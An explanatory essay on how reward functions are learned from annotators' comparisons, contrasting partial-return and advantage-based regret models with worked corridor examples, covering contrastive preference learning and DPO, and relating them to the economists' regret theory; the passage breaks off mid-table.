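# Regret in annotators' preferences: regret theory, disappointment theory and the advantage-based model of reward learning

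## How a reward function is learned from annotators' comparisons

Preference-based reward learning trains an AI system towards a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. People look at pairs of short recordings of the system's behaviour and say which of the two is better. A program uses their answers to estimate a reward function, which assigns a number to each step of behaviour, and the system then learns to behave in ways that maximise the total. When people compare chatbots' written answers, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Coyne (2026) calls it the dominant method of tuning language models to people's preferences in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*.

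Annotators compare recordings of behaviour, and their answers contain no numbers, so the program needs an assumption about how they choose before it can infer a reward. Most researchers assume that annotators add up the reward in each recording and tend to pick the larger sum. Others assume that annotators pick the behaviour with less regret, meaning how far each action falls short of the best one available. Economists have had a theory of regret since 1982, but they use the word differently, for the comparison of an outcome with what the other choice would have given.

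### A robot in a corridor

A robot stands in a long corridor with a goal at the right-hand end. The corridor is divided into cells numbered by their distance from the goal, so cell 3 is three steps away. The robot's current cell is the *state*. In every state the robot has two possible *actions*, a step towards the goal or a step away from it. A *transition* is a move from one state to the next through an action. In this corridor the action alone determines where the robot ends up, but on a slippery floor, for example, chance could also affect it. The robot receives a *reward* of −1 for each step, and the episode ends when it reaches the goal.

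Mathematicians call such a set-up a Markov decision process. It consists of the states, the actions, the probability of each transition, the reward and the probability of each starting state. It is "Markov" because the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action. Many versions add a discount factor, which shrinks rewards that arrive later, but the corridor has none.

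A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The best policy in the corridor is always to step towards the goal. From cell 3, this takes three steps and gives a total reward of −3, so the optimal value of the cell is V*(3) = −3. In general, V*(s) is the expected total reward from state s under an optimal policy, where "expected" means averaged over chance outcomes.

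Q*(s,a) is the expected total reward when the robot first takes action a in state s and behaves optimally afterwards. From cell 3, a step towards the goal costs 1 and leads to cell 2, so Q* is −1 + (−2) = −3. A step away costs 1 and leads to cell 4, so Q* is −1 + (−4) = −5. Subtracting V* from Q* gives the *optimal advantage* of an action:

A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s)

The step towards the goal has an optimal advantage of 0. The step away has an optimal advantage of −2, because the robot wastes one step and needs another to undo it. No action can have an optimal advantage above 0, because V* is already the value of taking the best action.

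### From choices to numbers

Unlike the corridor's reward, which was given, an unknown reward has to be learned from annotators' choices. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) popularised the procedure for doing this. The program took short stretches of behaviour, called *segments*, from simulated robot tasks and Atari games, and showed them to contractors in pairs, as clips of one to two seconds. After reading a sentence or two about the task, a contractor could pick a clip, call the two equally good, or declare them impossible to compare, in which case the pair was left out of the data. Meanwhile, a neural network was trained on the answers so far to serve as the reward function, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trained the policy on that reward. The improved policy then produced new behaviour for the next clips. Contractors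 took three to five seconds per answer on average. About an hour of their feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, for which it is hard to write a reward by hand.

The language-model version has much the same steps. As Coyne describes it, annotators rank possible outputs, the designers pool the rankings if several people judged the same output, a reward model learns to score any output, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model towards high scores.

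Annotators do not all choose alike. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two reasonable annotators may disagree, and a labeller may reward a confident answer that is wrong. So the link between reward and choice has to be a probability. A *preference model* is a formula that gives the probability that an annotator prefers one segment to another, given a reward function. The usual formula starts from some number f(σ) that measures how good a segment σ is, and makes the probability of choosing a segment proportional to the exponential of its number. Physicists know this as the Boltzmann distribution, psychologists and economists as the Luce-Shepard choice rule. For two segments it reads:

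P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = exp f(σ₁) / [exp f(σ₁) + exp f(σ₂)]

Dividing the top and the bottom by exp f(σ₁) leaves a formula in which only the difference between the two numbers matters:

P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp[f(σ₂) − f(σ₁)]) = logistic(f(σ₁) − f(σ₂))

The logistic function turns any difference into a probability, which is one half when the difference is zero and approaches 1 as the difference grows. RLHF researchers call this the Bradley-Terry model. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess, where the difference between two players' points estimates the chance that one beats the other.

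Christiano and colleagues took f to be the *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within the segment. Suppose that part of the corridor has a rough floor, where each step has a reward of −2 instead of −1. Two steps then have a partial return of −2 on the smooth floor and −4 on the rough floor. The difference is 2, so the probability that an annotator picks the smooth floor is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. Roughly one annotator in eight would still pick the rough floor. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, which would lower 0.88 to 0.84 and keep every probability between 0.05 and 0.95.

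To fit the reward, the program tries a candidate, uses the same calculation to find the probability of each answer the annotators gave, and adds up the negative logarithms of these probabilities. The sum is the *cross-entropy loss*, and the program adjusts the candidate to make the loss as small as it can. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood, since the reward with the smallest loss is the one under which the annotators' answers were most probable. A tie counts as half an answer for each segment.

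Say that 100 annotators compare the two floors and 88 of them pick the smooth one. Three candidate rewards, which differ only in how much better they make the smooth segment, then fare as follows:

| Difference in partial return under the candidate | Probability of picking the smooth floor | Cross-entropy loss over 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 69.3 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 36.7 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 49.8 |

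A candidate reward function that sets the floors' rewards too far apart also does badly, because it makes the twelve dissenting answers very improbable. The size of a learned reward difference therefore depends on how often annotators disagree. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) use this relationship in *SP3O*. They show several evaluators the same pair of segments, then apply the inverse logistic function to the share who prefer each segment to calculate the difference in perceived return.

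The comparisons determine only the differences between segments' total rewards. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the training of a reward model as logistic regression on reward differences, and warns against reading its raw score as an absolute utility. In the corridor, adding 2 to the reward of every step changes it from −1 to +1. Every two-step segment gains 4, so the differences and the loss stay the same. But with +1 for each step, the best policy is never to enter the goal. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, make this point about a small grid world, and suspect that it partly explains why researchers often force every episode to have the same length.

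### Two segments that each cost 2

Partial return also leaves out where a segment leads. Start the robot in cell 3 and record two segments of two steps each:

- approaching: cell 3, cell 2, cell 1
- retreating: cell 3, cell 4, cell 5

Both segments have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model gives each a probability of one half. But the approaching robot is one step from the goal and the retreating robot is five steps away. Knox and colleagues open their paper with a similar pair and say they suspect their readers will prefer the segment that moves toward the goal. This is an intuition rather than a measurement. Assmus and colleagues share it, arguing that in a goal-reaching task an evaluator would prefer to see the agent getting closer even when its average distance from the goal is the same in both segments. Their preference model adds an estimate of future reward to the rewards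 in the segment.

The partial-return model misses a difference in the corridor example, but it can also get the order wrong. Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is bound to hit the wall but has not yet lost any reward. In the second, it escapes a crash with a scrape and loses some reward. The first clip therefore has the higher partial return. The problem is milder in games such as chess and Go, where the reward stays constant until the end, so any two segments of equal length from the middle of play have the same partial return, however good or bad the moves.

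Despite this, the model is still widely used. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues called it dominant in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2023), and three years later Assmus and colleagues still found it in most of the literature.

Luck is a separate difficulty, which the corridor cannot show because nothing there happens by chance. In a choice from Knox and colleagues' 2022 paper, a safe action always brings 0, while a risky action either wins some amount or loses 10, with equal probability. If the win is 11, the risky action is worth ½ × 11 + ½ × (−10) = 0.5 on average, so it is better than the safe one. If the win is 9, it is worth −0.5 on average, so the safe action is better. But a clip of the risky action shows only a win or a loss. In both cases, partial return ranks the winning clip above the safe clip and the safe clip above the losing one,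 so the ranking doesn't show which action an annotator should prefer.

### Options, outcomes and states of the world

Averaging over chance in this way is the basis of decision theory, the field the economists' idea of regret comes from. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes economics and reinforcement learning as two cultures. Economists mostly try to infer from data what people want, while reinforcement-learning researchers mostly take the reward as given and look for a policy that collects it. The two groups also use words such as "agent", "model" and "policy" differently. "Regret" is another such word, and the confusion matters in reward learning because engineers there infer what people want, as economists do.

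The standard theory is *expected utility*. A utility function gives each outcome a number that measures how desirable it is. The expected utility of an option is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the probability of its outcome, and a rational person chooses the option with the highest sum.

There are two ways to write an option down. One is as a bare probability distribution, which economists call a lottery: 11 with probability one half, −10 with probability one half. The other goes back to Leonard Savage's work of 1954, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out. Savage starts from *states of the world*, the features of the world that the chooser cannot control and is unsure about, and describes an option by the outcome it yields in each of them. A stroll without an umbrella is "very comfortable" if it stays dry and "miserable" if it rains.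 A stroll with one is "comfortable" either way. (A state of the world is not the same as a state in a Markov decision process, which is merely where the robot stands.)

Two bets on one toss of a coin show what the bare distribution loses:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | +11 | −10 |
| Bet B | −10 | +11 |

The two bets have the same distribution of payoffs, and if we treat the payoffs as utilities, each has an expected utility of 0.5. But they win on opposite sides of the coin. Someone who takes bet A and sees tails has lost 10 and knows that bet B would have paid 11. Regret theory is based on this knowledge, which plays no part in calculating expected utility.

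Transitivity also matters for both fields. Preferences are *transitive* if a person who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, also finds C at least as good as A. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will trade A for B, B for C, and then C plus a small payment for A, ending up with the original option and less money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers still argue over whether a rational person's preferences must be transitive when the feature that stands out changes from one comparison to the next.

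The logistic rule cannot accommodate that argument because it uses a single number for each segment. If annotators pick A over B with probability 0.88, and B over C with probability 0.88, the two reward differences of 2 add up to 4, so under the rule they must pick A over C with probability 0.98. No reward function can therefore reproduce a preference cycle, in which most annotators favour A over B, B over C and C over A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two key assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model, that preferences are transitive and that only reward differences matter, and holds that both fail in practice.

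Replacing partial return with regret is now a common way to fix the problem in the corridor example. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) treats the two as the mainstream preference models. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge an unfinished piece of behaviour by imagining how it will continue and comparing it with the best that could have happened instead. But "the best that could have happened" is ambiguous when chance is involved. For example, a robot might step towards the goal, which is the right action, and slip on a wet patch that it would have avoided by waiting a moment. Its regret is zero if its action is compared with the best one available at the time, but equals the whole loss from the slip if the outcome is compared with what waiting would have brought. If annotators respond to regret,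 it is still unclear which of these they respond to.

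## Regret in reward learning: how far each action falls short of the best one

In 2022, Knox and colleagues proposed their alternative to partial return, in which an annotator prefers the segment that departs less from the best possible behaviour. They first measured this departure in tasks like the corridor, where the result of every action is certain, and then adapted the measure to tasks that involve chance.

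### Regret without chance

Consider a single transition from state s to state s′ with reward r. Before it, the robot could expect a total of V*(s) if it behaved optimally. After it, the robot has r and can still expect V*(s′). The regret of the transition is whatever has gone missing in between:

regret_d = V*(s) − [r + V*(s′)]

The d stands for "deterministic". *Outcome-based regret* is a more descriptive name, because the formula depends on what the robot collected and where it ended up.

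The retreating robot from the corridor moves from cell 3 to cell 4, which gives a regret of −3 − (−1 − 4) = 2, and then from cell 4 to cell 5, which gives −4 − (−1 − 5) = 2. The segment's regret is the sum, 4. Written out in full, the sum is

[V*(3) + 1 − V*(4)] + [V*(4) + 1 − V*(5)]

V*(4) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. However long the segment, the values of all the states in the middle cancel in the same way, which leaves

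regret_d(σ) = V*(start) − [partial return + V*(end)]

For the approaching robot, this is −3 − (−2 − 1) = 0. The preference model then uses the negated regret as the number f in the logistic rule:

P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = logistic(regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁))

The probability that an annotator picks the approaching robot is therefore logistic(4 − 0), or 0.98, where partial return gave one half.

The formula also puts the two clips of the car and the brick wall in the expected order. Knox and colleagues give no figures for them, so suppose that a crash has a reward of −100 and a scrape has a reward of −5. In the first clip, the car starts out safe (V* = 0), receives a reward of 0, and ends up bound to crash (V* = −100). Its regret is 0 − (0 − 100) = 100. In the second clip, the car starts where a scrape is the best possible outcome (V* = −5), receives a reward of −5, and ends up safe. Its regret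 is −5 − (−5 + 0) = 0. The first clip is therefore better by 5 when judged by partial return, but worse by 100 when judged by regret.

The two models agree in the special case where chance plays no part and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the episode. The starting values are then equal and the end values are zero, so only the partial returns can differ.

### Taking out the luck

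When chance affects the outcome, outcome-based regret can be higher for a good decision than for a worse one. In the earlier choice, a safe action brings 0 and a risky one either wins some amount or loses 10, with equal probability. If the win is 11, the risky action is better and V* is 0.5. But a risky segment that happens to lose has an outcome-based regret of 0.5 − (−10) = 10.5, compared with 0.5 for the safe segment.

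Knox and colleagues correct for this by adding the effect of chance to each transition. The effect of chance is the difference between what the step brought and what the action brings on average, [r + V*(s′)] − Q*(s,a). The bracket cancels against the one in the original formula:

V*(s) − [r + V*(s′)] + [r + V*(s′)] − Q*(s,a) = V*(s) − Q*(s,a) = −A*(s,a)

The regret of a segment is now the negated sum of its optimal advantages, or *advantage-based regret*. The table shows the correction at work for a win of 11 and a win of 9:

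| Win | Segment | Outcome-based regret | Effect of chance | Advantage-based regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | risky, wins | −10.5 | +10.5 | 0 |
| 11 | risky, loses | 10.5 | −10.5 | 0 |
| 11 | safe | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 9 | risky, wins | −9 | +9.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 | risky, loses | 10 | −9.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 | safe | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Advantage-based regret is the same for a win and a loss, because both follow from the same decision. It is zero for the better action and positive for the worse one. Outcome-based regret can be negative, as it is for both lucky wins. When each action has a certain outcome, the correction is zero and the two measures are equal.

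### What the model assumes about annotators

Knox and colleagues assume that annotators' errors follow the logistic rule, as in the partial-return model, and that annotators can tell optimal from suboptimal behaviour when they see it. They also assume that when luck affects the result, annotators judge the decision rather than the result.

The assumption about recognising optimal behaviour becomes less plausible as the task gets harder for the annotator. Knox and colleagues compare it to the common assumption in imitation learning that people can demonstrate a task nearly optimally. Assmus and colleagues object that annotators may not know the optimal policy at all, in which case they cannot estimate regret. Their own model only requires annotators to guess how well the policy they are watching will go on to perform. (Their printed version of the regret model has the sign of the advantage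 reversed, so it favours the segment with more regret.)

However, their model also leaves out the value of the starting state, which matters when two segments begin in different places. Suppose one robot walks from cell 10 to cell 8 while another retreats from cell 3 to cell 5, and the annotator expects both to head straight for the goal afterwards. The distant robot has a total of −2 − 8 = −10 and the retreating robot −2 − 5 = −7, so a model without the starting value ranks the retreating robot higher, even though it walked the wrong way. A regret model ranks the distant robot higher, because its regret is 0 and the retreating robot's is 4. Which robot an annotator would prefer is an empirical question.

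The assumption about luck is the most doubtful of the three. A lottery ticket is usually a bad purchase even if it wins, and under the model, annotators mark down the winner for buying it. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the result, and that their training and the interface affect which one they judge. The researchers suggest returning to the outcome-based formula for annotators who judge results. Their human data come from a task without chance, where the two formulas give the same number, so the data cannot test the assumption.

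### Which preferences reveal the right behaviour

Suppose that annotators follow a given preference model and compare every possible pair of segments of some length, infinitely often. Knox and colleagues call the model *identifiable* if every reward function that best fits these answers has the same optimal policies as the true reward function, even if the two functions differ.

They prove that the regret model is identifiable. With unlimited data, the best-fitting reward reproduces every choice probability exactly, so it ranks all segments by regret in the same order as the true reward does. The lowest possible regret is zero, and a segment reaches zero only if every action in it is a best action. The segments with the least regret are therefore the optimal ones, and together they contain every best action in every state, which determines the optimal policies. The proof holds for any choice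 rule, logistic or not, under which annotators pick the segment with less regret more than half the time and split evenly over ties. This includes annotators who always pick the segment with less regret.

The segments that rank highest by partial return may be lucky or short-sighted. In the example of the safe and risky actions, annotators who follow partial return without error rank the three clips in the same order whether the win is 11 or 9. A program could therefore learn a win of 9 from annotators for whom it is really 11, fit every answer perfectly, and then wrongly choose the safe action. Under the regret model, annotators prefer both risky clips to the safe one if the win is 11, and the reverse if it is 9.

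Knox and colleagues relate this to a distinction from utility theory. Preferences over outcomes reveal only an *ordinal* utility, which puts the outcomes in order. Deciding whether a gamble is worth taking requires a *cardinal* utility, which also fixes how far apart the outcomes are. Finding a cardinal utility requires preferences over the gambles themselves. Advantage-based regret supplies such preferences because it scores the action and ignores the result. Outcome-based regret has the same weakness as partial return. In the table above, it ranks the three clips in the same order for both wins.

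In principle, with enough data, the size of the win could be inferred from how often annotators make mistakes. Under the logistic rule, they would pick the safe clip over the winning one about once in 60,000 comparisons if the win is 11, and about once in 8,100 if it is 9. Knox and colleagues consider relying on these mistakes an "undesirable crutch", since it only works if people err exactly as the rule predicts.

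They also tested the point in small simulated grid worlds with a safe exit worth 50 and risky exits that gave one of two rewards at random. They generated 3,000 answers per world with each preference model, then fitted a reward using the same model. The regret model led to near-optimal behaviour in every world. The partial-return model without noise failed in every world where the gamble was to win 1,000 or lose 50, which is worth taking, and in every world where it was to win 100 or lose 1,000, which is not. With noise added to the answers, the partial-return model succeeded in the second set of worlds but still failed in the first.

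Partial return can also fail in deterministic environments. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a robot can either end the episode at once with a reward of −10 or take a two-step detour. If each detour step has a reward of −4, the detour is better, with a total of −8. If each has a reward of −6, the detour is worse, with a total of −12. But annotators who compare single steps by partial return give the same answers in both cases, because they always prefer a detour step to the exit.

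### Tasks that can end early or late

In the corridor, adding 2 to the reward of every step left the partial-return model's loss unchanged but made it optimal never to reach the goal. Noise in the answers does not help here, because the added constant leaves every choice probability the same. The problem arises in any task where episodes can vary in length. If all episodes from a given state have the same length, the constant adds the same total to each, so the best policy does not change.

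The regret model avoids this ambiguity. If every step earns +1, entering the goal is a mistake because the robot then stops earning reward. The model would therefore predict that annotators prefer a robot that stays away from the goal, and preferences for reaching the goal would be evidence against the candidate reward.

For partial return, Knox and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, which is to include segments that finish early and treat a finished episode as if it continued forever in an *absorbing state*, where every step has a reward of zero. A robot that starts in cell 1, enters the goal and stays there for one step has a partial return of −1 + 0 = −1. The approaching robot has −2, so the robot that finishes is ahead by 1. Adding 2 to the reward for every step before the end changes the totals to +1 and +2, which reverses the order, so researchers can now use the annotators' answers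 to tell the two reward functions apart. But the remedy assumes that people place no value on the time after the end, which may be false if, say, finishing frees the robot for other useful work. Other researchers normalise the learned reward or penalise large values, which also picks one of the equivalent reward functions, though they seldom explain why it should be the right one.

The partial return model has a further problem when segments are a single step long. The partial return of one step is just its reward, so comparisons between these segments contain no information about the discount factor, even though changing the discount factor often changes the best policy. Under the regret model, even single-step comparisons contain this information, because optimal advantages depend on what happens later.

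These proofs assume unlimited data. Knox and colleagues also compared the models with limited data in 100 randomly generated, deterministic grid worlds, again fitting each model to answers it had generated. When the models learned from 30 comparisons, both led to near-optimal behaviour in 66 worlds, only the regret model did in 17, and only the partial return model did in 7. The gap narrowed with longer segments, and the two models did about equally well with error-free answers about 20-step segments. This comparison shows how informative each kind of answer would be if people gave it, but not which kind they give.

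### The cost of calculating regret

The regret model is harder to fit than the partial return model because V* and Q* depend on the reward function, which the program is still adjusting. To calculate a segment's regret exactly, the program would have to work out the optimal behaviour again after every adjustment.

Knox and colleagues used an approximation instead. They described each step by six features, such as the type of road surface, and assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of these. For each policy in a collection, they calculated in advance how much of each feature it would accumulate from each state. Weighting these amounts by the candidate's weights and adding them up gives the policy's value under that candidate, and they used roughly the highest value in the collection as an estimate of V*. This was enough for small grid worlds, but it ran more slowly than the partial-return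 method, and the loss fluctuated so much that they kept the best reward found during training. It also isn't obvious how to choose the policies or the features for a complex task.

### Using the advantage as if it were a reward

Most reward-learning programs assume that annotators' preferences reflect partial return, so in 2023 Knox and colleagues asked what those programs learn if the preferences reflect regret instead. Both preference models add up one number per step. The program fits these numbers to the annotators' answers and treats them as rewards. If the answers reflect regret, the numbers are estimates of the optimal advantages.

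This mistake is harmless if the estimates are exact. In the corridor, the robot would receive 0 for each step towards the goal and −2 for each step away, so the best policy is still to walk straight to the goal. Knox and colleagues prove the general result for any reward function whose highest reward in every state is 0. No reward is positive, so no policy can achieve a total above 0, and a policy can always achieve 0 by choosing an action with a reward of 0 in each state. Every state therefore has a value of 0, so the best action is the one with the highest immediate reward, whatever the discount factor.

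Mistaking the optimal advantage for a reward can even speed up learning. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to add hints about the value of each state to a reward without changing the optimal policies. Using the optimal advantage as the reward is equivalent to adding the most informative hints possible. In 100 grid worlds, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm learned faster from estimated advantages than from the true reward. But this learning is unnecessary, because a program that knows the advantages can just take the action with the highest one.

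Estimates are rarely exact, though, and the errors matter if the highest estimated advantage in some state is not 0. Suppose that the program overestimates every advantage in the corridor by 1.5. A step towards the goal then scores 1.5 and a step away scores −0.5. The difference is still 2, so the estimates fit the annotators' answers equally well, and a robot that always picks the highest-scoring action still walks to the goal. But if a reinforcement-learning algorithm maximises the total score, stepping forward and back again earns 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. The robot can repeat this forever, so the best policy is never to enter the goal. If the scores are too low instead, every step lowers the total, and a robot that ought to keep going, such as one on patrol, will end the episode as soon as it can.

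Knox and colleagues therefore looked at *loops*, segments that start and end in the same state. They predicted that whether the highest total score of any loop was positive or negative would determine whether it was better to treat the estimated scores as rewards or to pick the action with the highest score directly. The two methods performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs in small grid worlds, and 73 of those 75 fitted the prediction. Including segments that continue in the absorbing state moved the highest score in each state closer to 0, but not all the way. Shifting the scores by hand so that the highest in each state was exactly 0 removed the difference in all 90 worlds they tried. They advise against doing this in practice, because it could change the best policy if annotators respond to partial return after all.

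*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* repeats the result that maximising the learned function still leads to an equivalent optimal policy, but omits the condition on which it depends. Knox and colleagues themselves warn against concluding that partial return is safe to assume, since programs that assume it often acquire an arbitrary bias towards ending the task or prolonging it.

### A second reading of language-model training

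The 2023 paper applies the same argument to the methods behind ChatGPT, DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. These methods treat each reply to a prompt as a single action, however long it is. They train the language model to produce individual replies with high learned scores, without adding up the scores over a conversation.

Choosing each reply by its score alone is odd if the score is a reward, because an early reply in a conversation affects later turns. Ignoring those turns amounts to setting the discount factor to 0, which Knox and colleagues call an unexplained decision. The choice makes sense if the score is an optimal advantage, which already includes the effect on later turns, so choosing the reply with the highest advantage is right for any discount factor. For example, when a user asks a vague question, a reply that asks for clarification has a low immediate reward because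 it provides little of value on its own. Its advantage may still be the highest available because it makes a good answer possible in the next turn.

The program does the same thing whether its scores are interpreted as rewards or as estimated advantages. The success of these chatbots therefore shows only that the method would be coherent if annotators responded to regret, not that they do. The interpretation matters when a developer wants to add up scores over a whole conversation, which is appropriate for rewards but risky for estimated advantages.

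### Learning a policy without a reward

If annotators' answers contain information about advantages, and the advantages determine the best action, then learning a reward function seems unnecessary. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) skips that step and trains a policy directly on the comparisons.

Their method relies on a version of reinforcement learning called *maximum entropy*, in which the robot receives a bonus for keeping its behaviour random. A number α sets the size of the bonus. The optimal policy then gives every action some probability, and a known result ties this probability to the advantage:

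A*(s,a) = α log π*(a|s)

Here π*(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s under the optimal policy. If α is 1 and the values of two actions differ by 2, the policy picks the better one with probability 0.88 and the worse one with probability 0.12. The logarithms are about −0.13 and −2.13, so the difference of 2 is preserved. (The best action no longer has an advantage of exactly zero, because V* now includes the bonus for randomness.)

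Hejna and colleagues substitute this into the regret model. With σ⁺ for the preferred segment, σ⁻ for the rejected one and no discounting, the probability of the annotator's answer becomes

logistic(α × sum of log π(a|s) over σ⁺ − α × sum of log π(a|s) over σ⁻)

Suppose a policy steps towards the goal with probability 0.88 in every cell of the corridor. The log-probabilities of the actions sum to about −0.25 for the approaching segment and about −4.25 for the retreating one. The difference is 4, so the probability of preferring the approaching robot is 0.98, as before. To fit the policy, the program adjusts the policy's action probabilities to make the annotators' answers as likely as possible. It doesn't need to estimate a reward or a value, or run a reinforcement-learning algorithm.

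The constant-shift problem also disappears, because the probabilities of all actions in a state must add up to 1, so their logarithms cannot all rise by the same amount. Hejna and colleagues prove that any policy the method learns is optimal for some reward function. They also prove that, with unlimited answers from annotators who follow the regret model, the learned policy is optimal for the annotators' own reward function.

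Different policies can also fit limited data equally well. For example, annotators might compare only the first two of three actions in a single state and prefer each equally often. A policy with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0 would fit these answers perfectly, but so would one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which mostly takes an action that nobody has evaluated. Hejna and colleagues therefore give the rejected segment less weight in the formula, which favours policies that stick to actions in the data.

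The experiments mainly compared contrastive preference learning with a method that first learns a reward and then applies reinforcement learning to it, using six simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer. When the robot received exact measurements of its surroundings and each segment appeared in only one comparison, contrastive preference learning did better on five of the six tasks. With camera images and equally few comparisons, the two methods did about equally well. Contrastive preference learning took 10.2 hours to train from images, while the other method took 16.5, and it used less than a quarter as many parameters. However, a program generated the preferences in these tests from estimated regret, so they were bound to fit the method's main assumption. Results with human preferences were mixed.

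*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons of replies without a separate reward model. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is a special case of their method in which each segment is one step long, both segments start from the same prompt, and the episode ends after the reply. The advantage of a reply is then its reward minus V* of the prompt. V* is the same for both replies, so it cancels when they are compared, and regret and partial return predict the same preferences.

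### Later versions

Researchers have since built on contrastive preference learning and questioned its use of the optimal advantage. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) uses a variant in which the advantage is α times the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the learned policy gives an action and the probability a reference policy gives it. This keeps the learned policy close to the reference policy, as DPO does.

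Cho and colleagues based their 2025 method, policy-labelled preference learning, on a criticism of the optimal advantage. As *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises it, the optimal advantage can fail to separate uncertainty in the environment from the behaviour of the policy that produced the segment, which distorts learning when the segments come from policies of varying quality. Both papers' methods take that policy into account. The 2026 paper measures the regret of a step as V*(s) − Q^μ(s,a), where Q^μ is the expected total reward if the robot takes action a and then follows its own policy μ, good or bad.

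In the corridor, suppose a robot in cell 3 steps towards the goal but, under its own policy, will waste two steps on the way. Ignoring the paper's penalty for departing from a reference policy, Q^μ is −1 − 4 = −5 and the regret is −3 − (−5) = 2. The advantage-based regret of the same step is 0, because the step itself was optimal. An annotator who follows the newer formula must predict what this robot will do next, as in the model of Assmus and colleagues, and also know what the best robot would have achieved.

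## Regret theory: comparing an outcome with what the other choice would have given

Advantage-based regret is determined as soon as the robot acts, before anyone knows the outcome. Economists use "regret" for a feeling that depends on the outcome, as with the two bets on one coin toss.

The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published their theory of regret in 1982. *The history of 'Regret Theory'* (Sugden, 2015) traces it to a sketch by Loomes, which used regret to explain many of the choices that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had observed in experiments. Both men already doubted the standard model of rationality, and Loomes had once asked Sugden why transitivity counts as one of its axioms. David Bell and Peter Fishburn independently published very similar theories in the same year. Bell's paper, *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, argues that expected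 utility seems to fail because it describes outcomes by money alone. People who learn that another option would have been better feel a loss that the money doesn't measure, and they may give up some money to avoid it.

### From feelings to a formula

Suppose a person chooses between options A and B, and that in some state of the world A gives x and B gives y. Loomes and Sugden start from the *choiceless utility* u(x), which is the pleasure x would give if it came without any choice. But someone who chose A also knows that B would have given y. If y is better than x, they feel *regret*, which makes x worth less to them. If y is worse, they feel *rejoicing*, which makes x worth more. Loomes and Sugden assume that people foresee both feelings and take them into account when they choose.

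Say that x has a choiceless utility of 10 and y has 4. This particular person never rejoices, and their regret costs them 0.2 times the square of the difference. In this state, choosing A is worth 10 and choosing B is worth 4 − 0.2 × 6² = −3.2. The state therefore favours A by 13.2, made up of the original difference of 6 and the 7.2 of regret that A avoids. The *regret function* φ converts the original difference into the full one, so here φ(6) = 13.2. The person adds up these amounts over all states, weighted by probability, and chooses A over B when

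sum over states s of p(s) × φ(u(A in s) − u(B in s)) > 0

The function is symmetric in the sense that φ(−d) = −φ(d), so each state counts against B by as much as it counts in favour of A. This holds even for someone who feels regret but never rejoices, because φ measures the difference between making one choice and making the other.

Loomes and Sugden also assume *regret aversion*, which means that φ is convex (curves upwards) for gains, so one large difference counts for more than several small ones with the same total. In the example, φ(3) = 3 + 0.2 × 3² = 4.8, so two differences of 3 count for 9.6, while a single difference of 6 counts for 13.2. Herweg and Müller (2019), in *Regret Theory and Salience Theory*, point out that the basic theory does not require regret aversion, but that the assumption is needed to explain the choices that inspired the theory.

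If φ is a straight line instead, say φ(d) = kd with k above 0, the rule becomes

k × [expected utility of A − expected utility of B] > 0

If regret grows in proportion to the difference in utility between the two outcomes, φ is linear and regret theory reduces to expected utility. People could then feel a great deal of regret, foresee all of it, and still choose as if they felt none. Regret theory's predictions differ from those of expected utility only when φ is curved.

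Most of the remaining examples use u(x) = x^0.8, which makes each extra pound add a little less utility than the one before, and φ(d) = d^1.5 for positive differences, with φ(−d) = −φ(d). The exponents are illustrative, but they produce all of the theory's best-known predictions.

One of these concerns attitudes to risk. Setting utility equal to money isolates the effect of regret. Suppose someone then chooses between a sure 1 and a ticket with a 1% chance of 100. The ticket's rare win counts for 0.01 × 99^1.5 = 9.85, and its frequent loss for only 0.99 × 1^1.5 = 0.99, so the person takes the ticket. For the same reason, the same person pays 1 to insure against a 1% chance of losing 100. Somasundaram and Diecidue (2018), in *Regret theory and risk attitudes*, therefore expect regret-averse people to seek risk when a gain is unlikely and to avoid it when a gain is likely.

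### The same payoffs, matched differently

Under expected utility, only the probability of each payoff matters. Under regret theory, it also matters which payoffs occur together. Suppose that someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets and that option A pays 20 with probability 0.4, while option B pays 12 with probability 0.6. The winning tickets could be separate:

| | Tickets 1–40 | Tickets 41–100 |
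|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 12 |

Or they could overlap:

| | Tickets 1–40 | Tickets 41–60 | Tickets 61–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 0 |
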